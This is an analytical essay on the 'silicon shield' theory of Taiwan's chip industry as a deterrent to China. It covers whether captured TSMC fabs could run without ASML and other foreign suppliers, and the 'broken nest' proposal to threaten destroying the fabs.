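# The "silicon shield" and the "broken nest" proposal to destroy TSMC's chip factories

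## Why TSMC is said to protect Taiwan, and why critics doubt it

The "silicon shield" is the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's computer chips deters China from attacking the island, which Beijing regards as part of China. Most of these chips come from one firm, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In 2021, the political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a related strategy called "broken nest". They want Taiwan to ensure that conquering the island would do China more harm than good, partly by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories.

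TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in 1987, makes chips that other firms design. A chip factory, or fab, builds up layers of microscopic switches and wiring on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The most difficult step is lithography, which uses light to print the pattern of each layer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Chipmakers also label each generation of chips in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

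Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips came from Taiwan. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) at over 90 percent in 2025. Taiwan's share depends on which chips count as advanced. Van Gerven, in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, cites older estimates by the research firm TrendForce that Taiwan had 68 percent of world capacity for chips at 16/14 nanometers and below, and 80 percent for processes that use extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV).

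AI developers need these chips because training and running large models takes enormous computing power. US firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, and TSMC makes them, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

Strategists distinguish two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm even if the attack succeeds.

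### Where the phrase comes from

The journalist Craig Addison put the idea into a newspaper column, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, on September 29, 2000. Addison (2000) pointed out that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. A Chinese attack would cut off much of that supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. Addison thought this made American military action "highly probable", and compared it to the Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with Kuwait. A book with "Silicon Shield" in its title was due the following September, according to Addison (2001) in the *Taipei Times*.

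Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularized the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2021 article for *Foreign Affairs*. By then it covered two claims, which the online magazine Domino Theory separates: that China would not invade for fear of losing its own chip supply, and that the United States and others might intervene to secure theirs. The first is deterrence by punishment, since losing the chips would hurt China even after a successful invasion. The second is mostly deterrence by denial, since American intervention could make the invasion fail.

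The argument in Addison's column depends almost entirely on American intervention. He says little about China's own stake beyond remarking that President Jiang Zemin's son was a partner in a Shanghai chip project with a Taiwanese businessman.

### Would China put its own chip supply at risk?

Supporters of the shield start from China's exposure to trade. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* says China would lose more than any other economy because it is the world's leading trading country. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, published in 2023 by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, accepts part of this argument. It grants that the chip industry discourages China from using force by giving it more to lose, but holds that Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible than about the economic damage. CFR expects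 that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the consequences.

A declaration of independence is the hardest case for any deterrent, because Beijing would then believe it had the most to lose by not attacking. It is therefore weak evidence about ordinary years, when Taipei declares nothing. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) responds to the more common objection, that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. He agrees that it did, but argues that China has not invaded because the drawbacks have outweighed the benefits for 75 years. The chip industry has been one factor in that calculation for the past 25 years.

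That seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the item is. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) examines more broadly whether supply-chain chokepoints deter war.

What China would lose without Taiwan's chips has changed since 2021. In 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. China still buys most of its chips abroad. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts domestic chips at about 30 percent of Chinese consumption in 2025, against a government target of 70 percent. Taiwan supplied about 36 percent of China's chip imports, according to a 2024 Domino Theory article. But China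 now has about half of the world's manufacturing capacity for older kinds of chips, so it could replace some of what it would lose.

The change has been faster in AI chips. Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market in 2024 and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had 23 percent, according to estimates in KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Nvidia's share has since collapsed. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, would raise its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 90 percent of it from Chinese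 customers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible.

However, the Chinese-made chips that buyers are switching to are worse and in short supply. SMIC, which lacks EUV machines, has struggled to get past the 7-nanometer generation. The best Chinese-made chip of late 2025, Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Chris McGuire, writing for CFR in December 2025, estimated that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even under deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output. The research group Epoch AI sees memory as the bottleneck. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth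 memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The lithography gap may eventually close. CSIS cites reports that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have built an EUV machine with parts from older ASML models. China has also reportedly begun mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, which focus light through a film of water to print smaller patterns. But in September 2026 Lee still described ASML as the only manufacturer of EUV systems.

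China has no substitute for TSMC's best chips, but an invasion would cut off few of them because American controls already withhold most of them in peacetime. McKinney uses this point against advocates of export controls, arguing that peacetime restrictions reduce the technological shock Washington can add in a war. The Trump administration has loosened the controls slightly by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip one step below the company's best. Large purchases would rebuild some of China's dependence, which may be one reason Beijing tells Chinese firms to avoid H200s unless absolutely necessary. This half of the shield now rests mostly on the general economic damage a war would cause, and Taiwan's chips account for only part of that damage.

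### The factories as a prize

A country that cannot buy the best chips might decide to take the factories. In a speech that appeared online in June 2022, the Chinese economist Chen Wenling argued that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan, saying "we must seize TSMC". Chen was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research group under China's top economic planning agency (The Japan Times, 2022). The trade publication eeNews Europe wrote that her speech might be a response to McKinney and Harris's proposal to destroy the fabs.

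McKinney also cites Chen Feng, a popular columnist who described Taiwan's chip industry as a springboard that could lift China out of middle-income status. McKinney concedes that such statements may not be conclusive. Remarks by two commentators, one of whom was discussing a hypothetical response to sanctions, are not evidence of a government plan, but they do refute the claim that nobody in China thinks about Taiwan in these terms.

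Against the prize theory, CFR argues that China's goal of unification is older than the chip industry, and that China could not operate the fabs anyway without American and allied equipment. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China could gain from a war even if it could not run the fabs, or if they were ruined, because they would stop supplying the United States. American companies lead in AI largely because they have better chips, nearly all from Taiwan, while export controls have left China with much less to lose from a halt in production. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, they might attack to close the gap.

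The argument depends on Chinese leaders holding a particular belief about AI, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that nobody outside the leadership knows whether they do. They call it debatable whether Xi Jinping thinks human-level AI is near, and say China seems more interested in using AI in robotics and other applications. They also expect politics to remain the main factor, and list reasons for China to be cautious, including a fragile economy and doubts about its military's readiness. Still, their scenario reverses the logic of the silicon shield, because an attack would increasingly hurt only the United States as it came to depend more on Taiwan and China came to depend less.

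### Would the United States fight for its supply?

The United States clearly depends on Taiwan's chips. CFR estimates that replacing lost Taiwanese capacity would take years, and in 2023 Apple's most advanced chips could come from only one building on TSMC's campus. Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* lists the F-35 fighter and secure military communications networks among the systems that use TSMC's chips. It is harder to establish whether this dependence would lead the United States to send forces to defend Taiwan.

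The journalist Julien Oeuillet, writing in the Taipei Times in June 2025, calls the shield a myth. He argues that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 and supported the island when it was a dictatorship with little or no chip industry. In his view, it would do the same if Taiwan had the economy of Guam, because of the island's location. His date is too early, since President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would not intervene militarily over Taiwan and reversed himself only after the Korean War began that June. Even so, the American commitment began 37 years before TSMC was founded.

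Oeuillet's history proves that Washington does not need chips as a reason to defend Taiwan. Chips could still strengthen the case for doing so, just as new risks could deter China despite its long-standing wish for unification. A president undecided about a war with a nuclear power might give heavy weight to the economic damage. The evidence that chips have already increased US support is weak. Domino Theory counted at least 41 notifications to Congress of new arms sales to Taiwan after talks on a TSMC plant in Arizona began in 2017, compared with 27 in the decade before. But China's military also grew a great deal in those years, which alone could explain the increase.

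Some critics worry mainly that belief in the shield leads Taiwan to neglect its own defense. Christopher Vassallo argued in *The 'Silicon Shield' Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* (The National Interest, 2022) that the shield invites Taipei to "seek security in vulnerability" and to leave its defense to foreign customers. If China attacked anyway, he argued, too few Americans would come to save an island that had spent too little on its own forces. He wanted Washington to rely less on Taiwanese fabs, partly to frighten Taipei into arming itself. The think tank Defense Priorities also holds that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low military spending. Neither offers a way to separate the effect of that belief from the many other things that keep a defense budget down. Concern about Taiwan's defense spending has continued through later budgets. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's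 global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reported that David Feith, a former White House official, told a Taipei forum in June 2026 that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but that underinvestment in asymmetric defense would be a concern.

Lyle Goldstein, an American specialist on China, objects to the shield because he fears it might work. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's huge investment in the United States may come to look like "a large bribe" that gives Americans an economic interest in protecting Taiwan and could drag them into a war. He does not think protecting chip plants justifies fighting China, a nuclear power with far more at stake, close to its own coast. Although he is arguing about what the United States should do, his prediction is close to Addison's, since the trap exists only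 if the United States would fight over chips.

### What the plants in Arizona change

Goldstein expects TSMC's American plants to tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. But the usual fear in Taiwan is that Americans will care less about the island once they can get their chips from Arizona.

TSMC chose Phoenix for its first advanced American site in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion. It raised the commitment to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026. The US Commerce Department's announcement on the NIST website gives a total of 12 facilities. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) breaks these down into ten fabs and two advanced packaging plants, and adds a research center. Advanced packaging joins finished chips and memory into a working unit.

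Much of this is still planned. The first fab has mass-produced 4-nanometer-class chips since late 2024, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona*. TSMC has declined to say when it will spend the latest $100 billion, and Tom's Hardware says the pledge depends on demand.

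Washington has pressed for more. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) reported this as a demand that American factories make half the chips the US needs, though people have read it as half of Taiwan's production. Lutnick said the split was in Taiwan's interest because it was the only effective way to counter Beijing's threats. He put the necessary investment at more than $500 billion, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary Pressures Taiwan*.

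Taipei refused within days. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that Taiwan had never made such a commitment and would not agree to one, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025). The two governments reached a trade deal in January 2026, under which Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States. In September 2026 Lutnick went further and said that Taiwan would bring 40 percent of its chip production to America. Chen and Chi asked trade officials in Taipei to confirm this for *Lutnick*, their report for the broadcaster TaiwanPlus, but got no answer before it aired.

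John Cheng, a retired businessman writing in the Taipei Times in October 2025, thinks the fear of losing the shield is misplaced. He argues that the United States would defend Taiwan to prevent the collapse of the regional order, not to protect TSMC. In his view, spreading production while keeping innovation at home makes the company "a trusted global partner" instead of a single point of failure. This convinces only someone who already accepts that Washington has other reasons to fight. Addison's argument required TSMC to be an indispensable supplier, not just a valued partner.

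TSMC's Arizona plants could make Taiwan safer. If China is tempted to cripple American AI by cutting off Taiwan's fabs, every chip that can be made entirely in Arizona reduces that temptation. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick pointed out in August 2025 that chips from Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, and they thought meaningful American independence unlikely before 2030. Until then, the United States needs Taiwan almost as much as before, and China may be tempted to act while that is still true.

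## Whether captured factories could keep running

Even if China captured TSMC's fabs, it might be unable to run them. Foreign suppliers could withhold materials and chemicals. ASML and other toolmakers could stop servicing their machines, and ASML could reportedly shut down its EUV machines remotely. The fabs could also be wrecked, deliberately or in the fighting. The evidence for each of these four possibilities is different, as is the time China would need to recover, but people often combine them into a single claim that captured fabs would be useless.

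### Mark Liu's answer

The best-known version of the claim comes from TSMC's Mark Liu, in an interview aired on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* on July 31, 2022. Zakaria asked whether TSMC's place in China's high-end supply chain was a danger to Taiwan or a deterrent, since Beijing might decide it needed "total control" of such a valuable asset. Liu replied, "Nobody can control TSMC by force." He said an invasion would leave the factory "non-operable" because it relies on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis".

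Liu's answer covers the loss of supplies and service. He did not mention a remote shut-off, announce a plan to sabotage the fabs, or estimate how long they could run on the stocks they had. He had an obvious motive to make the fabs sound worthless to an invader, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but engineers and analysts outside the company describe the same dependence on supplies and service.

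Liu also gave modest support to one of the silicon shield's two claims, that China would fear for its own supply. Chinese customers then made up about 10 percent of TSMC's business. If their most advanced components suddenly disappeared, he said, the turmoil would reach China too, so "people will think twice".

### The reported remote shut-off

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 21, 2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the two companies had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in an invasion. Two sources said US officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that ASML, when the Dutch government asked about the threat, had assured it that the company could disable TSMC's machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to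 assess the risks.

The reported shut-off applies only to EUV machines, of which TSMC has ordered more than any other chipmaker. ASML regularly services and updates these machines, and the sources said the company could shut them off as part of that work. They also said the machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. If that is right, an invader would have trouble keeping them running even if nobody used the shut-off.

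According to the story, however, ASML offers some customers, including TSMC, joint service contracts under which the customer does part of the routine maintenance and has access to the machine's system. Some of the knowledge needed to maintain the machines is therefore already in Taiwan, among people an invader might persuade or force to stay at work.

ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US Departments of Defense and Commerce did not respond. The public has only unnamed people's account of what a company told a worried government, and a company in that position has reason to sound confident.

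Later retellings go further than the original statements. Liu's explanation in his CNN interview was about supplies and diagnosis, but the Bangkok Post version, which misdates the interview to September, presents it as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. The anonymous sources described a capability that came with ordinary servicing, while Pham and Scholten write that ASML and TSMC "reportedly developed a kill switch system", which suggests something designed for an invasion.

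ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has since said that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to the Chinese technology outlet 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). That makes it harder to hide a machine from ASML, but it does not confirm that ASML can stop one.

The 2024 story leaves open whether ASML or anyone else could reverse a shut-off, whether it would do lasting damage to the machine, who would have the authority to order it, and whether anyone has tried it on a working production line. Of these unknowns, reversibility matters most for deterrence. If ASML could switch the machines back on, China might hope to get them running again through a peace settlement. An irreversible shut-off would be much closer to sabotage.

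### Can an invader capture a supply network?

Pham and Scholten turn Liu's point into a general theory about war. Imperial Japan got oil by seizing oil fields in Southeast Asia, but they argue that conquest no longer secures the most complex goods, because no single territory contains everything needed to make them. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. Chip design software is mostly American, and many of the specialty chemicals are Japanese.

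They concede that a self-sufficient TSMC would give China a reason to invade, since China could seize the fabs and jump straight to the technological frontier. They think the deterrent is the foreign network behind TSMC, which they call the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026) uses qualitative comparative analysis to identify which combinations of conditions regularly accompany escalation, or its absence, in international crises. It finds that trade in global value chains, where different countries contribute different stages of a product, is generally pacifying. It also warns that bringing production home can unintentionally make war more likely. A separate case study of semiconductors illustrates how the mechanism would work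 between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

This result may not apply directly to Taiwan. A pattern across many crises does not show how much Beijing would sacrifice for unification. Comparing crises also reveals more about what stops a dispute from escalating than about what prevents one from starting. And the case study is about an event that has not happened, so it cannot test the theory.

Pham and Scholten think the deterrent works best against a full-scale invasion. They hope it could also discourage blockades and "gray zone" pressure (coercion short of open war), provided that governments credibly signal which Chinese actions would bring retaliation. But threatening to cut off the fabs' supplies would add little against a blockade, because China would already be cutting them off itself.

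Like McKinney, they think that peacetime export controls weaken the deterrent. They also worry that quarrels between Washington and Europe could split the coalition that controls the network. That worry seems overstated for a captured fab because, by their own account, the supply chain breaks if any one essential supplier drops out. Even if the coalition split, one holdout that China couldn't replace would be enough to break the chain.

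Even a perfectly reliable network would only deny China working fabs. It would not discourage a Chinese leadership that wanted the island for political reasons, and in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's scenario, China would count fabs that nobody can run as a success.

### Copying an EUV machine and keeping one alive

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (July 2026), gives the most detailed account of what the machines need. They doubt that China could copy an EUV machine soon enough to matter for policy, even if it got hold of one. A machine has over 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems, from about 5,000 suppliers. It makes its light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second.

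Each of these subsystems is hard to build, but they think getting them all to work side by side is harder. Each gives off heat, vibration or contamination that can upset the others, and the tolerances are often smaller than an atom. Even vibration from passing traffic can disturb the machine. ASML and its suppliers learned to manage these problems over decades of failures and repairs, and much of what they learned is not written down. Taking a machine apart would therefore not show how to make its parts work together.

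An EUV prototype reportedly built in Shenzhen had not yet made a chip when news of it broke in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

An army that captured TSMC's fabs would have working machines in production lines already tuned to them, so it would not have to copy the equipment at first. The difficulty of copying would matter later, when parts wore out and China had to make replacements.

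Maintenance would become a problem much sooner. Gilli and colleagues describe roughly 10,000 ASML support engineers working twelve-hour shifts, day and night, inside customers' fabs. The machines need continual adjustment, spare parts and software updates. An engineer trains for close to a year before working on one unsupervised. One engineer noticed by touch that a cooling hose was slightly warped. If it had burst, the machine would have stopped.

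Materials are a further obstacle. A few Japanese-headquartered companies supply most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical in which the pattern forms. Tokyo Electron has essentially the entire market for the equipment that applies and develops it for EUV. Only two or three companies make the blanks for the plates that carry the chip patterns. Switching to a new photoresist is slow even for a willing chipmaker, which has to test it with the lithography machine and every surrounding step. A bad photoresist can give off molecules that contaminate the machine's optics.

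This evidence supports Liu's point about supplies and service, but it doesn't bear on the remote shut-off or establish how long an EUV machine would run without outside support. Local engineers could probably extend that time, since ASML trains support staff in Taiwan, among other places, and TSMC's own staff already do some of the maintenance. If enough of them cooperated, they might keep part of a fab running by using parts from some machines to repair others, though the number of working machines would shrink.

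### The machine that may or may not be in China

An EUV machine running in China without ASML's help would come closest to testing whether captured factories could keep running. In June 2026 it emerged that Washington suspected there was one. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that Lutnick had raised the matter with ASML executives in a series of meetings. ASML answered that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", or any component specially designed for one. Shilov (2026), in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, quotes the company calling the rumors "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation".

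ASML also argued that a machine weighing about 180 tonnes could hardly be moved unnoticed, and that nobody could operate one without the company's knowledge because the machines need constant servicing. According to 驱动之家, ASML's inventory lists 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China. Anonymous US officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but they declined to share evidence.

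No public evidence supports the accusation, so it does little to weaken Liu's claim that captured fabs would stop. ASML's denial does little to strengthen the claim, because part of the denial assumes, as Liu did, that the machines cannot run without ASML. Proof that a smuggled machine was making chips would be the best evidence yet against Liu's claim, while a machine that reached China and sat idle would be good evidence for it.

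### What the older machines could still make

The reported shut-off does not cover DUV machines, which TSMC uses on its older production lines and for many of the less demanding layers of its newest chips. SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines alone by printing several patterns in turn on the same wafer, a method called multi-patterning. Gilli and colleagues consider the method inefficient, prone to defects, and increasingly uncompetitive at 5 nanometers and below. So if China held the fabs but could not run the EUV machines, it might still make large numbers of ordinary chips and some fairly advanced ones.

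China can already make chips with DUV machines at home. It has stockpiled hundreds of them from ASML, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that Huawei will be able to use such machines to print huge quantities of advanced chips unless the United States and its allies tighten controls. TSMC's older lines would give China more capacity but few new capabilities.

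Whether those lines would keep running without foreign service became a practical question in November 2026, for reasons unrelated to an invasion. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. The American Enterprise Institute also recommends limits on servicing. The Dutch government and ASML oppose the bill.

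Fouquet argued against it at an event held by the news company Semafor. He said that if ASML's engineers left, others would immediately take over the work under another brand, and ASML would only lose its view of how the machines were running. He said this had already happened to some other toolmakers, whose Chinese customers kept producing after losing official service. This account comes from *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha.

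Fouquet has a commercial interest in the Chinese market, which provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and servicing is steadier income than selling machines, as 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) points out. ASML stressed in June how much its machines need servicing, when that helped show that none could be running secretly in China, but in November Fouquet stressed that they would keep running well without it. Both claims can be true, because the first was about EUV machines and the second was about DUV machines, which are simpler and which Chinese technicians have worked with for years. Still, the November argument is a reason to doubt that all of TSMC's fabs would stop working. Chinese technicians could probably maintain the older lines if they could also get the chemicals.

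Replacing worn-out DUV machines with Chinese ones would take longer. The Chinese immersion machine reportedly in mass production is for 28-nanometer chips, according to 快科技. Gilli and colleagues doubt that it is in mass production, because they count only five units due for delivery in 2026 and regard the machines as still in development.

### Months or years

Nobody has published a good estimate of how long captured fabs would stay idle. The advanced lines would probably stop first, fairly soon after parts and service ended. The older ones might run at reduced output or restart within months. If the embargo held, the advanced lines could stay idle for years, until China could make EUV parts and the matching materials itself.

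Liu's claim that a captured fab would be "non-operable" depends partly on the Dutch, Japanese and American governments continuing to withhold supplies and service. The same dependence on TSMC's chips that is supposed to protect Taiwan would give them a reason to relent. If China won quickly and makers of phones, cars and data center equipment ran short of chips, some governments might prefer TSMC's fabs running under Chinese control to not running at all. Beijing could plan on that and accept a stoppage of a year or two.

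Some critics of the broken nest proposal think that destroying the fabs is unnecessary because they would stop running anyway. This argument is fair for the first months of an occupation but weaker for later years, because governments could lift an embargo, which could allow an intact fab to restart but would not restore a wrecked one.

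## The Broken Nest proposal and whether its punishment would be enough

McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College quarterly *Parameters*, proposes a package of punishments. Destroying TSMC's fabs is only one of them, though people usually remember the proposal as a plan to do just that. McKinney and Harris also want the United States to reassure Beijing, so that China would find it easier to leave Taiwan alone.

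### Why they would not rely on American forces

McKinney and Harris assume that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to stop it. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. This account is secondhand and gives no evidence that China could meet its goal.

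Roger Cliff, a China specialist at the War College, rejects the premise. He argued in *Broken Nest*, a 2022 podcast about the article, that the United States could still prevent a conquest if it concentrated on a few key capabilities. McKinney himself has since emphasized how hard an invasion would be. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion*, a 2024 interview, he pointed out that American planners in 1944 wanted close to 300,000 troops to take the island from 98,000 Japanese soldiers. At the same ratio, China would need about half a million to overcome Taiwan's 169,000 active troops.

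Confidence among US policymakers has still weakened. Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* (2026) cites the 2025 National Security Strategy as a sign that some of them doubt they could defeat an invasion. But Beijing's own estimate of its chances is what matters for the broken nest strategy. If Chinese leaders expected to lose, they would have a good reason not to attack, whether or not the fabs would be destroyed.

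McKinney and Harris also argue that the threat of a great-power war is dangerous and increasingly hard to believe. According to Brookings, each country fighting could lose tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and the war could cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars. Even if the United States won, it would have to keep defending Taiwan indefinitely. Beijing may reasonably doubt that an American president would accept all this.

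McKinney and Harris think that sending more forces to restore the threat would mean an arms race that the United States could not easily win. Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, objected in a reply in *Parameters* that China had already been building up its forces for 25 years while the United States was busy in Iraq and Afghanistan. McKinney and Harris conclude that Taiwan and the United States should threaten punishments that don't require Americans to fight.

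### The proverb and the package

The name comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. In a podcast about the article *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), McKinney compared Taiwan under the status quo to an unbroken nest, because its ties with China, the United States and the region benefit all of them. An invasion would break the nest, and China would lose those benefits too.

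McKinney and Harris took some of their inspiration from Mao Zedong. In 1975 Mao told Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable", being full of counterrevolutionaries. The strategy aims to make it unwantable again, through these measures:

- Taiwan would buy weapons suited to stopping a landing, such as truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, mobile rocket launchers and sea mines. It would also prepare its citizens for civil disobedience and guerrilla war.
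- Taiwan and the United States would plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", above all the destruction of TSMC's fabs.
- The United States and its allies would offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and plan their evacuation, since people with the right skills are the key to rebuilding a ruined industry.
- Taiwan would announce plans to hit fabs on the mainland with cruise and ballistic missiles, including SMIC's plant in Shanghai.
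- The United States would prepare economic sanctions in advance, including a ban on chip exports to China that South Korea and other allies would join.
- Washington might signal that after an attack it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons.

McKinney and Harris wrote that none of these punishments would be enough on its own, but that together they might be. In the podcast debate *Broken Nest* (2022), McKinney, Harris and Chan disagreed about how much the other measures add to the threat against the fabs. McKinney complained that everyone focused on the economic part, and Chan answered that it was the strongest. In his view, an insurgency would not frighten a government whose paramilitary police have decades of experience crushing unrest. Taiwan is an island that China could cut off, and most of its people live in cities and have no experience of guerrilla war. Harris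 agreed that Taiwan was not ready, but said it should prepare.

Chan was also unimpressed by the threat that China's neighbors would arm themselves, because they were already doing so. He thought a Chinese victory might even push South Korea closer to Beijing. The nuclear signal is harder to dismiss, since new nuclear-armed neighbors would be a lasting problem for China. But they would also be a problem for the United States, and the allies might seek nuclear weapons after the fall of Taiwan even without a signal from Washington.

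The package is less peaceful than the phrase "nonmilitary punishment" suggests, because it would include Taiwanese missile strikes on Shanghai. McKinney and Harris admit that the strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that Chinese leaders would consider an act of war, and that Beijing might otherwise strike American forces first. Chinese leaders could easily see American help in planning the missile strikes as such an act.

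### Making it easier for Beijing to wait

McKinney and Harris consider reassurance as important as punishment. They want to reduce what Beijing believes it loses by leaving Taiwan alone. They think this perceived loss has grown because people in Taiwan feel less and less Chinese, and because Beijing suspects the United States of taking the island back under its protection. If Chinese leaders decide that peaceful unification has become impossible, they may see force as the only option left.

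McKinney thinks Beijing has become less willing to wait for unification. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping said it might take a hundred years or a thousand, but McKinney reads a 2021 Communist Party resolution as setting a 2049 deadline. Public opinion may add to the pressure. McKinney and Harris's longer study, *Deterrence Gap* (2024), cites two surveys from 2019 to 2021 in which 53 and 55 percent of Chinese respondents supported unification by force. A 2013 survey found 7 percent. Different researchers ran these surveys in different ways, so the true rise may be smaller.

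To make restraint more acceptable to Beijing, the 2021 article recommends that Washington state clearly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that the United States has no plans to support independence. It suggests that the United States might also reduce its forces in the region once the punishments were in place. The 2024 study adds that the president should rule out stationing troops permanently in Taiwan. It also recommends ending gestures that irritate Beijing without strengthening the island. McKinney and Harris count 27 "firsts" of this kind, such as Donald Trump's phone call with Tsai Ing-wen before he took office.

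Chan and Cliff both objected that the reassurances in the original article were already American policy. That criticism fits the 2021 list better than the 2024 one, which would require Washington to stop things it was doing. Chan also denied that Beijing stood to lose more and more by holding back, because polls consistently show that most Taiwanese want to keep the island's ambiguous status. But people can prefer that status because independence might mean war, and still feel less Chinese every year. Beijing has reason to worry about this shift in identity even if support for the current status holds.

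Reassurance also has a credibility problem. Harris told ChinaTalk that if he were Taiwanese, he would not want deterrence to depend on who occupies the White House. An American promise not to support independence depends on that just as much, since the next president could drop it. Harris's 2022 explainer for Defense Priorities would have Taiwan and its neighbors do most of the work of deterring China while Washington convinces everyone that the status quo can last, which makes the American part of the bargain the less reliable one.

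### A worked example

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how punishment and reassurance work together. Suppose Beijing is sure it can conquer Taiwan, values the conquest at 100, and expects the fighting to cost 40. Restraint costs it 20, and losing the fabs would cost it 120. If p is the probability Beijing gives to the fabs' destruction, invasion pays only when

100 − 40 − 120p > −20

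Beijing does better by attacking when p, the probability of destruction, is below two thirds. The threat therefore deters an attack only if Beijing believes destruction is at least that likely. If reassurance lowers Beijing's loss under restraint from 20 to 5, the threshold falls to about 54 percent, and a less believable threat would be enough.

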